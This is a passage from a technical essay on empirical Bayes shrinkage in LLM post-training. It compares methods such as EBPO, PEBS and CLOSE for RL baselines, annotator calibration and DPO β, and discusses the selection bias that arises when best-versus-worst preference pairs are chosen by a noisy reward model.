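| 4 | 58.7 | 64.4 | +5.7 | 14% |
| 8 | 54.3 | 65.5 | +11.3 | 7% |
| 16 | 63.2 | 64.6 | +1.5 | 4% |
| 32 | 62.9 | 62.4 | −0.5 | 2% |

The gain disappears in larger groups, as predicted. *OPPO* (2026), which mainly changes how much credit each token gets, beats GRPO by 3.5 to 3.9 points at every group size from 4 to 32, so the gain doesn't disappear simply because GRPO improves with group size and leaves less room for other methods.

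The 11-point gain at eight responses is harder to explain. GRPO scored lower with eight responses than with four, although more responses should make its baseline more accurate. If GRPO had scored somewhere between its results at four and 16, EBPO's lead would have been 2 to 7 points. Han and colleagues repeated each evaluation 32 times, but this doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The comparison at 32 responses is also uncertain, because two of the five benchmark scores behind EBPO's average match those reported for the larger Qwen3-14B to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error.

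EBPO also differs from GRPO in dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, and in learning from groups in which every response is wrong. Under the Beta distribution, 52% of groups of eight responses would be entirely right or entirely wrong, as would 34% of groups of 32. (The measured shares were 3 to 5 percentage points lower in training runs with a smaller model.) EBPO gives every response in an all-wrong group a negative score, which Han and colleagues call an informative signal. But if the policy has no chance of solving the prompt, this signal is only noise, because changing the probabilities of its usual responses would not raise the expected reward.

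The order of the training data is also part of the method. For the results above, Han and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the problems into nine topics and trained on one topic at a time, so that the running average would better suit the current prompts. The baselines used the same order. In a separate test with shuffled data and four responses per prompt, EBPO's average on Qwen3-8B fell from 64.4 to 60.0, only 1.3 points above GRPO with ordered data. On Qwen3-14B, shuffled EBPO and ordered GRPO both averaged 59.9.

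The proof that ordering helps assumes that the running average adapts quickly to each new topic, but Welford's algorithm gives equal weight to every value since the start of training. If the nine topics were equally large, the last would have only a ninth of the weight in the average at the end of training. The benefit of ordering may therefore come partly from something other than a better centre for shrinkage.

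### Shrinkage baselines without the other changes

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar baseline in *Shrinking the Variance*, and their experiments isolate the effect of shrinkage better. For each response, they compute the prompt's average from the other responses and shrink it towards the average for the other prompts in the batch. They also estimate the amount of shrinkage from the other prompts. The baseline is therefore independent of the response it applies to, so a bad choice of shrinkage makes the policy gradient noisier but does not bias it.

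Zeng and colleagues measured the baselines' accuracy on saved versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, estimating each prompt's solve rate from 128 responses. They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school math problems with five random seeds. In both experiments, they compared their method with the same baseline without shrinkage.

| Responses per prompt | Reduction in baseline error | Accuracy without shrinkage | Accuracy with shrinkage |
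|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 58.3% | 58.9% |

The reduction in baseline error gets smaller as group size grows, as theory predicts. The accuracy gains average 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.2 calculated from the individual runs. This is good evidence that shrinkage helps, but the individual gains are too noisy to show whether they also get smaller with group size. A better baseline has a limited effect on the gradient. With two responses per prompt, shrinkage cut the baseline's squared error by 39.4% and the gradient's by 12.5%.

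Zeng and colleagues also tried the method with a reward model trained on human preferences, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Win rates rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on the first version of Arena-Hard, from 5.6% to 7.4% on the second, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on the second version's creative writing prompts. So the method isn't limited to right-or-wrong rewards, although it still doesn't involve the KL strength.

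Another test used three mixtures of logic puzzles of different sizes. The more the puzzles varied in difficulty, the less the method shrank the group averages, because more of the difference between them was real. It beat the baseline without shrinkage on all three mixtures, by 3 to 6 points.

These methods adapt the amount of shrinkage during training, but not across prompts. Zeng and colleagues prove that the best amount of shrinkage is the same for every prompt, and EBPO also uses one S for all prompts at a given step. A Beta prior with parameters a and b would also shrink every group by the same proportion, because the posterior mean keeps a fraction n/(n + a + b) of each group's distance from the prior mean, and n is the same for all groups. Both methods therefore resemble a well-tuned single β more than a per-example one.

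### Other centres and other weights

Later methods mostly change what the baseline shrinks towards. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a prompt's solve rate towards its own results from earlier passes through the data. Each new pass multiplies the old counts of right and wrong responses by a discount factor, because the policy has changed since. After many passes, the weight on the past approaches the discount factor. With eight responses per prompt, the method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and colleagues chose the discount factor empirically for each model, at 0.5 and 0.75, rather than estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data as in empirical Bayes.

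*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) groups prompts by meaning and shrinks each prompt's estimate towards the recent average for similar prompts. This gives each prompt a more relevant shrinkage target without reordering the data. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BV-Blend averaged 51.7 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for GRPO.

The weight BV-Blend gives to past data depends only on how precisely it estimates the average for similar prompts. A posterior mean would also account for the noise in the current group and the differences between prompts of the same kind. For example, a thousand algebra problems could give a very precise average solve rate of 50% even if half were trivial and half impossible. BV-Blend would give this average a large weight, although none of the problems has a solve rate near 50%.

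*EvoSteer* (2026) shrinks in several stages, using averages for the task, its category and the whole dataset. *BASIS* (2026) generates only one response per prompt and estimates the baseline from the other prompts in the batch. A version that shrinks this estimate towards zero performed about as well as the unbiased version, so shrinkage doesn't always add much when a method already shares information between prompts.

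DIAG is closer to DPO because it builds preference pairs. Chen and colleagues estimate the centre of the shrinkage from the data but set its strength by hand. The shrinkage affects which topics they sample, not how training treats the resulting pairs.

### PEBS: calibrating individual annotators

PEBS, the method from Raj, addresses the problem that people use rating scales differently. One annotator might give most responses between 60 and 80, while another uses the full range from 0 to 100. PEBS assumes that

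rating = slope · reward model's score + offset + noise

with a separate slope and offset for each annotator. It fits both by least squares and then shrinks them towards the population averages, using the posterior-mean formula. Unlike EBPO, it subtracts the average sampling variance when it estimates τ², and replaces a negative result with zero.

PEBS is fully adaptive because it applies more shrinkage to annotators with fewer ratings. The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated language model responses, giving between 6 and 144 ratings each. By Raj's variance estimates, for an annotator with 6 ratings, PEBS would keep about 56% of the distance between their fitted offset and the population average. For an annotator with 144 ratings, it would keep about 97%.

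The table shows the error in predicting held-out ratings for 1,394 users, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | n/a |
| Separate line for each user | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting each person separately. Shrinkage reduces the error of those separate fits by a further 1.7%, and it matters more when ratings are scarce. PEBS beats the common line once users have five ratings each, while separate fits need about 20 to match that line. With about three ratings each, PEBS does worse than the common line.

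PEBS was less accurate than the common line for 28.1% of users. Raj warns that if people from under-represented groups tend to supply fewer ratings, the method will pull their estimates hardest towards the average. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. P-GenRM, which groups users into learned types, reached 8.13% in the same test.

PEBS leaves accuracy on preference pairs unchanged, at 68.34%. An increasing line cannot change which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy must stay the same if every slope is positive. One user in the sample had a slightly negative slope, but the measured accuracy was still identical. The method can improve only measures that depend on the size of a score, such as the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs. This loss fell by 5.7%, but a minority of users accounted for the gain, and the change on a typical pair was close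 to zero.

In further tests, shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking the slopes as well added about one percentage point to that reduction. The benefit from offsets appeared even after Raj randomly permuted the reward scores, which removed all information about the responses. Much of PEBS's gain therefore comes from learning that some people give higher ratings than others. This doesn't help with preference pairs, because when one person rates both responses, the offset cancels from the difference.

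### Where PEBS fails, and two training experiments

Raj also tested PEBS on HelpSteer2 by treating its five rating scales, which include coherence and verbosity, as five annotators. When the reward model was trained on coherence ratings, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. With Mistral-Small-22B, the error fell by 20%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect.

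The two reward models that failed gave every response nearly the same score, which makes the slope of a line hard to estimate. Raj observed this pattern but does not treat it as a proven cause. Another possible reason is that τ² was estimated from only five "annotators". When Raj trained the reward models on verbosity ratings instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% to 43% with all four base models.

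Raj tested the effect on policy training in a small experiment, using PPO to train a Qwen2.5-7B policy with a separate reward model. With uncorrected rewards, performance collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, but with PEBS rewards it did not collapse. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one policy and one reward model.

In a second experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new policies with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B and by 12.9 for Mistral-7B. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from shrinkage. When the same user rated both responses, a correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores doesn't change which one the reward model prefers, so relabelling with uncorrected scores should produce the same labels.

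### From baselines and ratings to β

Estimating a prior from many examples works well in these settings and should also work for preference pairs. In simulations based on PRISM, estimating τ² from 1,394 users, rather than knowing it, raised the error by only about 0.2%.

EBPO and PEBS can both measure noise directly, because EBPO generates several responses to every prompt and PEBS has at least six ratings from each PRISM user. A single preference label does not allow this. Raj's experiments also show that formulas for continuous ratings can fail on preference data. A formula for predicting the benefit of PEBS from a small pilot was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four rating datasets. On MultiPref, where annotators chose between responses on a five-point scale, it predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

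Mistakes in β would also do more harm. A badly shrunken baseline in the method of Zeng and colleagues makes training noisier without changing the objective, whereas a badly chosen β_i changes the objective and therefore how far the policy should move on that pair.

These methods also do not show that adaptive shrinkage beats a tuned uniform factor. EBPO and the method of Zeng and colleagues both use uniform factors. PEBS adapts to each annotator, but Raj compares it with separate fits for each annotator and with one line for everyone, not with a single shrinkage factor tuned for all annotators.

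The slopes in PEBS come closest to a per-example β. If an annotator responds to reward margins only half as strongly as the average person, the right correction in DPO is to halve β for that annotator's pairs, as in the earlier example of careless labelling. When an annotator has given few labels, a trainer could shrink this adjustment towards the population average, as PEBS does with slopes. Using PEBS slopes to set β assumes that people who use a narrow range of ratings are also less consistent when they choose between two responses. Someone who rates everything between 60 and 80 might still choose very reliably, in which case halving β for that person would be a mistake.

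## When examples come from different populations

Every estimate so far, including the PEBS slopes, is shrunk toward a prior fitted to the whole dataset. A single prior fits poorly if noisy examples differ systematically from clean ones, or if the dataset mixes groups that have little in common. Shrinkage may then lower the average error while moving the estimates for some examples away from their true values.

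### Noise that predicts the true value

Jiafeng Chen's *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* studies what happens when prior independence fails. It uses data from the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from low-income families in each US Census tract fare as adults. One measure is the chance that a Black child with parents at the 25th percentile of income reaches the top 20% as an adult. Tracts with many low-income Black households have precise estimates because they supply more data, but they also tend to be poorer and offer worse prospects. The noisiest estimates therefore tend to come from the tracts with the best prospects.

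Standard shrinkage pulls every estimate towards one overall mean and pulls noisy estimates hardest, so it underestimates noisy tracts whose true values tend to be above that mean. Chen compares a tract in Englewood, New Jersey, with a noisier one in East Richmond, California. The Richmond tract's raw estimate is about five percentage points higher, and tracts with its noise level also average about five points more than tracts with Englewood's. Both facts favour Richmond, yet standard shrinkage ranks Englewood higher.

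Chen then simulated data modelled on 15 measures from the atlas. The table shows how much of the possible reduction in squared error each method achieved, where 0% means no improvement on the raw estimates and 100% means doing as well as someone who knows the true prior. CLOSE is Chen's own method. All the methods first adjusted for tract characteristics such as the poverty rate.

| Method | Median of 15 measures | Range |
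|---|---|---|
| One normal prior (standard) | 72% | 46% to 90% |
| One prior of any shape | 81% | 52% to 92% |
| CLOSE, normal shape | 93% | 89% to 96% |
| CLOSE, any shape | 95% | 91% to 98% |

Letting the centre and spread of the prior depend on the noise level helped more than letting the prior take any shape. Without the adjustment for tract characteristics, the standard method's median fell to 31%, and on one measure the method was much worse than the raw estimates. This was partly because it gave precise tracts more weight when estimating the prior mean, so those tracts set the centre for all the others.

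A housing programme in Seattle used shrunken estimates to recommend the top third of tracts to families. Chen repeated this exercise with the real estimates for the 20 largest commuting zones. To score the choices fairly, Chen added noise to each estimate to produce two independent copies, then chose tracts with one and evaluated them with the other. On 4 of the 15 measures, the tracts chosen with standard shrinkage were worse than those chosen with the raw estimates. For the measure described above, the chosen tracts averaged 6.8% with standard shrinkage, 7.8% with the raw estimates and 10.2% with CLOSE.

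CLOSE and the standard method tied on the measure that the Seattle programme used, the average income rank of all children. For that measure, noise and true values are only mildly dependent once tract characteristics are taken into account, so the standard method does not fail on every measure in the dataset.

### How CLOSE works

CLOSE assumes that each true value has the form

g_i = m(σ_i) + s(σ_i) · t_i

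Here m and s are smooth curves giving the centre and spread of the true values at each noise level, and t_i has mean zero, variance 1 and the same distribution at every noise level. The method has three steps:

1. Regress the estimates on their noise levels. The noise averages out, so the fitted curve estimates m. The average squared distance from the curve at a given noise level, minus σ², estimates s².
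2. Subtract m(σ_i) from each estimate and divide by s(σ_i). The rescaled estimates satisfy prior independence, so one prior fits them all. Chen estimates it by nonparametric maximum likelihood, as Jiang and Zhang did.
3. Calculate the posterior mean of each t_i, multiply by s(σ_i) and add m(σ_i) back.

If t_i is normal, the result is the familiar formula with a centre and a prior variance that depend on the noise:

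posterior mean = m(σ_i) + b_i · (ĝ_i − m(σ_i)), with b_i = s²(σ_i) / (s²(σ_i) + σ_i²)

If the curves are right, this is the best rule linear in ĝ_i, whatever the shape of the prior. It also did nearly as well as the full method in the simulations, so it is a sensible place to start.

Learning two curves takes more data than learning two numbers. Under prior independence, the excess error over the ideal rule falls roughly as 1/n. When the curves have two derivatives, it falls roughly as 1/n^0.8, and Chen proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the centre and spread also depend on five other variables, the rate slows to roughly 1/n^0.4.

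Chen argues that ignoring those other variables is less risky than ignoring noise. If a researcher leaves out a useful variable, the shrunken estimates lose some accuracy but should still be more accurate than the raw ones. They can become less accurate than the raw ones if the researcher ignores the link between noise and true values.

### A worked case with preference pairs

The problem is slightly different for preference margins. If the order of the two responses is random, the average margin is zero at every noise level, so the spread of the margins can depend on the noise but their centre cannot.

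Suppose 90% of pairs come from common prompts, where the true margins and the noise each have a variance of 1. The other 10% come from specialized prompts, such as questions about drug interactions. Few annotators can judge these, so the noise variance is 4. But one answer is often right and the other badly wrong, so the true margins have a variance of 9. A trainer who fits a single prior to all the pairs might use the average variance of the true margins, τ² = 1.8.

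| Rule | Factor, common | Factor, specialized | Error, common | Error, specialized | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.30 |
| Best uniform factor | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 2.93 | 0.75 |
| Adaptive, one τ² | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 4.67 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive, τ² for each type | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.77 | 0.73 |

Adaptive shrinkage with one prior variance does worse than a tuned uniform factor, and on the specialized pairs it does worse than no shrinkage. With the right prior variances, the noisier pairs should keep more of their estimates than the clean ones. But even the right prior variances improve on the uniform factor by only about 4%, so a trainer who is unsure how the spread varies with noise loses little by using a single β.

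Estimating τ² by maximum likelihood can increase the error further, because it gives more weight to the precise pairs. Here the estimate would be near 1.15, raising the error on the specialized pairs to 5.6. The looser version of the unbiased risk estimate is safer. The best rule here would give noisier examples larger factors, but the looser version never does this, so it would fall back on the uniform factor.

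With β0 = 0.1, the right β for the specialized pairs is 0.14, but the single prior gives 0.32. The difference matters most where the reference model is wrong, because a high β preserves the reference model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives the wrong one of two short answers 20 times the probability of the right one, and the estimated margin in favour of the right answer is 1. With β = 0.14, the optimal d is 6.9, and the policy chooses the right answer about 98% of the time. With β = 0.32, the optimal d is only 3.1, and the policy chooses the right answer 53% of the time.

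The numbers in this example are invented, but a trainer can check for the pattern by averaging ĝ_i² − σ_i² within bands of similar noise, which is the first step of CLOSE. If prior independence holds, the averages should be about equal. They may differ when ĝ_i comes from votes, because log-odds are noisiest for lopsided pairs, which also have large margins. Chen points out that transforming the vote shares can remove this mechanical link, but the number of observations may still predict the true value. For example, if developers collect extra votes on contentious pairs, the best-measured pairs will have unusually small margins.

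The centre can also be wrong if the trainer orders the responses by something informative and uses an offset. Suppose the response with the higher probability under the reference model always comes first. On common prompts it might be better by 1 on average, but on specialized prompts worse by 1, because the reference model repeats a popular misconception. The average over the whole dataset is 0.8. A specialized pair with an estimate of −2 and a shrinkage factor of 0.2 should have a posterior mean of −1.2. Shrinking towards the overall average gives +0.24, which favours the response with the misconception. Shrinking towards zero gives −0.4, which has the right sign but is too close to zero.

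### Shrinking within groups

Pairs differ in more than noise level. A dataset may combine coding questions with creative writing, or safety refusals with matters of style, and a margin that is typical of one group may be rare in another. One remedy is to fit a separate prior to each group. Sorting problems by topic in EBPO was similarly meant to give each prompt a more relevant average.

Weinstein, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean*, do this with groups of similar noise variance. Each estimate moves towards its own group's average, and the fraction of the distance removed is

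c · (average noise variance in the group) / (variance of the group's estimates)

up to a maximum of 1. The constant c is 1 − 2·(largest noise variance / average noise variance)/(n − 1), or zero if that is negative, where n is the size of the group. The expected total error never exceeds that of the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. This largely avoids the conflict described earlier between minimax rules and sensible shrinkage, because the noise variances within a group are nearly equal.

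Weinstein and colleagues suggest dividing n examples into about n^(1/3) groups of equal width on a logarithmic scale of noise variance. For 60,000 preference pairs, that is about 39 groups. They tested the method on batting averages, where better players tend to get more at-bats and therefore have more precise averages. It matched the best nonparametric methods that others had applied to the same data and clearly beat the other empirical Bayes methods.

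Sinha and Hart object that noise variance is often the wrong basis for forming groups. Grouping by variance works well when true values change smoothly with the noise, because examples with similar noise then have similar true values. If the two are unrelated, the groups don't differ systematically in their true values, and the method does worse than using an unbiased risk estimate to choose one rule for the whole dataset. Sinha and Hart instead look for clusters in the true values and variances jointly, which also means the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups.

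Smaller groups give worse estimates of the prior. With equal noise, c is (n − 3)/(n − 1), so a group of three or fewer gets no shrinkage. If the true values are normal, a group of n achieves 1 − 3/n of the possible improvement, which is 25% for a group of 4, 70% for 10 and 97% for 100. For randomly ordered preference pairs, the centre is known to be zero, so the fraction is 1 − 2/n, as given earlier.

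Efron and Morris considered when to combine groups in a 1973 paper, for measurements with equal noise. The next table applies the same calculation to two groups of equal size, with a noise variance of 1 and true margins centred on zero. The last column shows roughly how many pairs each group needs before separate factors work better than a shared one.

| Variance of true margins in the two groups | Error with a shared factor | Error with separate factors | Pairs needed per group |
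|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 400 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 100 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 17 |
| 0.25 and 1.75 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 8 |

Small groups are worth separating if they differ a lot, but groups that barely differ are not, whatever their size. A large preference dataset can support dozens of groups, but combining several classifications leaves few examples in each group. Splitting 60,000 pairs by 20 domains and 10 languages leaves an average of 300 per cell, and splitting those cells among 100 annotators leaves an average of three.

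Shrinking towards a regression prediction, as Kou and Yang did with batting averages, avoids some of this problem. If the effects of domain and language are additive, 29 coefficients can describe all 200 cells. For randomly ordered pairs, the trainer would use the regression to model the prior variance instead of the centre. Chen tested a similar approach, a version of CLOSE in which the centre and the logarithm of the prior variance are both linear in log σ. Its median score in the simulations was 89%, compared with 72% for the standard method, although it has only four parameters.

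### Who bears the remaining error

Even a well-chosen prior produces larger errors for unusual groups than for typical ones. Suppose we want to estimate how strongly each of several language communities prefers detailed answers to short ones. The true values across communities have mean 0 and variance 1, but one small community has a true value of 3. The table gives the expected squared error for this community as it supplies more labels and the noise variance falls.

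| Noise variance | Raw estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Shrinkage helps even this outlier when the community has supplied almost no labels, because the raw estimate is nearly useless, and it does little harm when the community has supplied many. It does the most harm in between, when there are enough labels to show that the community is different but shrinkage still pulls the estimate halfway to the prior mean. At that noise level, shrinkage also halves the average error across all communities, so a trainer who looks only at the average would see a clear success.

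PEBS similarly raised the error for some users while lowering the average error. Efron and Morris's limited-translation rule would partly protect an outlying group.

The Census tracts show how misleading an average can be. In Chen's simulations with tract characteristics included, standard shrinkage reduced the squared error on all 15 measures, including the four on which it chose worse tracts than the raw estimates. Chen proves that choosing the top m of n items by estimated posterior means costs, in expectation, at most

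2 · √(n/m) · (root-mean-square distance between the estimates and the ideal posterior means)

Estimates close to the ideal ones therefore lead to good choices, but estimates can have less error than the raw ones and still lead to poor choices.

A uniform factor is safer in one respect, because multiplying all the estimated margins by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. If a specialized pair had a larger estimated margin than a common one, the policy should still move further on it. An adaptive rule with the wrong prior for the specialized pairs can reverse that order, so that the policy moves least on those pairs even though it has the most to learn from them.

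### Disagreement that more labels cannot remove

So far we have assumed that each pair has one true margin, but people may want different things. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a short answer and choose it nine times out of ten, while the other 20% prefer a detailed answer just as consistently. If the training data don't identify the annotators, the short answer wins 74% of the comparisons. With β = 0.1, DPO fits this with d = 10.5. If the reference model was indifferent between the two answers, the policy then gives the short one more than 99.99% of the time.

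Collecting more labels removes the sampling noise but not the split in preferences, so the shrinkage rule eventually leaves β at β0. One person in five still almost never gets the kind of answer they prefer.

A trainer might raise β on such pairs to keep the policy more varied. With β = 0.5 the policy would give the short answer 89% of the time, and with β = 1 it would do so 74% of the time, matching the vote. This match depends on the reference model having given both answers equally often. If it already favoured short answers, a higher β would preserve that bias. Neither setting gives each person the answer they want.

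Pooled labels can even favour the response that people like less on average. Suppose 80% of people slightly prefer response A, with a margin of 0.6, and 20% strongly prefer B, with a margin of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 53% of comparisons, so DPO moves the policy towards A, although the average margin across people is 0.12 in favour of B. This happens because each comparison records only a choice, so the minority's strong preferences count for little more than mild ones would. Shrinking the learned margin towards zero would reduce the error but could not change which response the policy favours.

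Such cases are probably common, since taste and vague prompts explained most of the opposed preferences that Zhang and colleagues examined.

Comparing agreement within and between groups can show which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. Suppose annotators split evenly on a pair. If everyone is guessing, any two annotators will agree half the time. If there are two equally large groups, each 90% consistent in opposite directions, two people from the same group will agree 82% of the time and two from different groups 18%. To run this test, the trainer must know who labelled what, and can find only the groups they think to compare. Asking the same people twice, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, shows whether annotators differ in stable ways, but not which groups they belong to.

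If the annotators were guessing, the estimated margin is mostly noise, and the trainer should shrink it. If the groups differ in something that the prompt reveals, such as language, the policy can learn a separate answer for each, and the trainer should estimate their margins separately. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the groups, the developers have to decide whether to follow the majority, weigh how strongly people feel, or let users state what they want, however well σ_i² is estimated.

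## When training pairs were selected by a noisy score

The calculations so far mostly assume that developers picked preference pairs at random. For many datasets, developers instead sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this recipe as increasingly popular, often with five responses per prompt. The reward model has often overrated the top response and underrated the bottom one, so the score gap exaggerates the difference in quality.

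### The best and worst of eight

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a prompt. Their true qualities are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 2.0 above the mean and the bottom score about 2.0 below it.

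The score gap therefore averages 4.0. Half the variance in the scores is noise, so on average half of each response's distance from the mean is noise, and the true quality gap averages only 2.0. Economists call the overestimate of the top-ranked item the winner's curse. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Losers*, point out that estimates for low-ranked items are too low for the same reason. The score gap between the best- and worst-scoring responses includes both errors.

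The label is usually right. With a score gap of 4.0, the higher-scored response is truly better about 98% of the time. Plain DPO uses only the label, so the exaggerated gap does not affect its loss. It does affect methods that use the gap as ĝ_i to set β, an offset or a soft label. Without shrinkage, a gap of 4.0 gives a target of d = 40 at β0 = 0.1, but the true difference in quality justifies only about 20.

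Sampling more responses makes the overestimate larger, though the true gap averages half the score gap in every case. With two responses, the score gap averages 1.6 and the true gap 0.8, and with 400 they average 8.4 and 4.2.

### Why a posterior mean needs no further correction

The shrinkage factor for two responses chosen at random is also one half, because their difference has a prior variance of 2 and a noise variance of 2. Halving every gap, or equivalently setting β_i = 2·β0, therefore gives the right average gap for best-and-worst pairs without further correction for selection.

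A posterior distribution already takes account of all the data, so telling someone who has seen all eight scores which one was highest adds nothing. Philip Dawid made this general argument in 1994, and Senn (2008) explains it with an example in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* uses Tweedie's formula to correct the largest of many estimates without modelling the selection.

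Senn's simulation generated ten true values at a time with a variance of 1 and added measurement noise with a variance of 4, so the right shrinkage factor is 0.2. Senn kept one of the ten at random in 500 runs and kept the one with the highest measurement in another 500. The slope of the true values against the measurements was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest ones.

This protection depends on the prior. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 true values and selected the 932 whose measurements were furthest from zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the 932 with the right prior, but for only 65.4% with a flat prior, which means no shrinkage. Across all 100,000, the flat-prior intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time.

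It also depends on using all the relevant data. Some prompts are easier to answer well than others, so responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) considers ten candidates with a noise variance of 4, where half the variance in true values is common to the whole group. Applying the usual factor of 0.2 to a winning score of 3.25 gives an estimate of 0.65. Knowing that 3.25 was the highest of the ten scores lowers the right estimate to 0.40, because the other nine were lower and the group is therefore probably not a strong one.

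When the trainer subtracts one score from the other in a preference pair, whatever the two responses have in common cancels, so the prior variance must be the variance of quality within prompts. If average quality also varied between prompts with a variance of 1, the total variance would be 2, and a trainer who used the total would get a shrinkage factor of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

### Corrections that hold for every prompt

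The factor of one half is right on average across prompts, but not for each one. If all eight responses to a prompt are equally good, noise alone produces an average score gap of 2.8. Halving it leaves 1.4, although the true gap is zero. When the responses differ widely in quality, halving makes the estimated gap too small. Frequentist methods aim instead for a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are.

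Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, develop such methods and illustrate them with a job-training trial at 13 sites, only one of which showed a large gain in earnings. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the best-looking site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

They propose two corrections. The conditional method is valid for whichever option wins, and the hybrid method is valid on average over the options that might win. In the 50 largest US commuting zones, they applied both to neighbourhoods chosen for their estimated effect on children's adult incomes. The table shows the average estimated gain compared with the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers lived.

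| Method | Estimated gain in income rank (percentile points) | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The conditional guarantee makes the intervals 19 times as wide as the conventional ones. Intervals that wide for every pair would give a trainer little basis for setting individual values of β. A guarantee for each prompt also matters less in training than in choosing one job programme, because a network combines evidence from thousands of prompts. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) studies the harder problem of making many such selections at once, which is closer to a dataset with one winner per prompt.

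Andrews and colleagues' criticism of empirical Bayes is more relevant here. They found that a normal prior reduced the winner's curse in the neighbourhood data but did not remove it. In simulations, intervals based on that prior contained the true values between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone, and did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted badly. A Bayesian correction for selection depends on an accurate prior, and the way developers build preference datasets makes the prior easy to get wrong.

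### Fitting the prior after the selection

Suppose the trainer receives only the best-and-worst pairs, shuffles the order of the two responses, and estimates τ² by the usual method. In the eight-response example, the squared score gap averages 17.6. Subtracting the noise variance of 2 gives a τ² estimate of 15.6 and a shrinkage factor of 0.89 instead of 0.50. At β0 = 0.1, the average target is d = 36, so almost all of the exaggeration remains.

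The subtraction fails because selection changes the noise. Among the selected pairs, the squared noise in the gap averages 5.4 instead of 2, and the noise tends to have the same sign as the true difference.

Keeping the top response first causes a different error. The gaps have a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 1.3, which is less than the noise variance. The estimate of τ² is therefore negative, so the trainer sets it to zero and shrinks every gap to the mean, which is twice the average true gap.

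Selection also invalidates the earlier check for a dip at zero. The selected gaps cluster around 4 and −4, with few near zero, even though the qualities in this example are normally distributed. Applying Tweedie's formula to these gaps would wrongly enlarge the smaller ones.

The remedy is to fit the prior to all eight scores before discarding any. The scores for a prompt have a variance of 2, and subtracting the noise variance of 1 gives the correct prior variance of 1. The other six scores can also help with individual prompts. If the eight scores vary no more than noise would make them, the responses are probably about equally good, and the gap needs more shrinkage than usual. A dataset that contains only the chosen and rejected responses lacks this information.

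### Selection on information the model leaves out

Dropping pairs with small score gaps does no harm by itself if the trainer fitted the prior first, because the trainer still has the gap that determined whether each pair was kept. The posterior is wrong when the developers selected pairs using something that the trainer's model leaves out.

For example, developers might ask two annotators about each pair, drop the pairs on which they disagree, and publish one label for each remaining pair. With the Beta prior used earlier, one vote implies a preference rate of 73%, and two matching votes imply 82%. At β = 0.1 the right target is d = 14.8, but a trainer who treats the label as one vote would aim for 9.9.

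The error can also go the other way. Suppose the developers send disputed pairs to a third annotator and publish only the final label. The winning response has two votes out of three, which implies a rate of 62% and a target of 4.9. In a dataset that mixes unanimous and disputed pairs, the true targets differ by a factor of three, but every pair has the same kind of label.

Repeated scoring is a less obvious case. In another example from Yekutieli, students' true abilities and the noise in their test scores both have a variance of 1. A college admits everyone who scores above zero, and one admitted student scored 1. If each student takes the test once, the best estimate of this student's ability is 0.5. If each student instead retakes the test until they score above zero, and only that score counts, the best estimate is 0.10.

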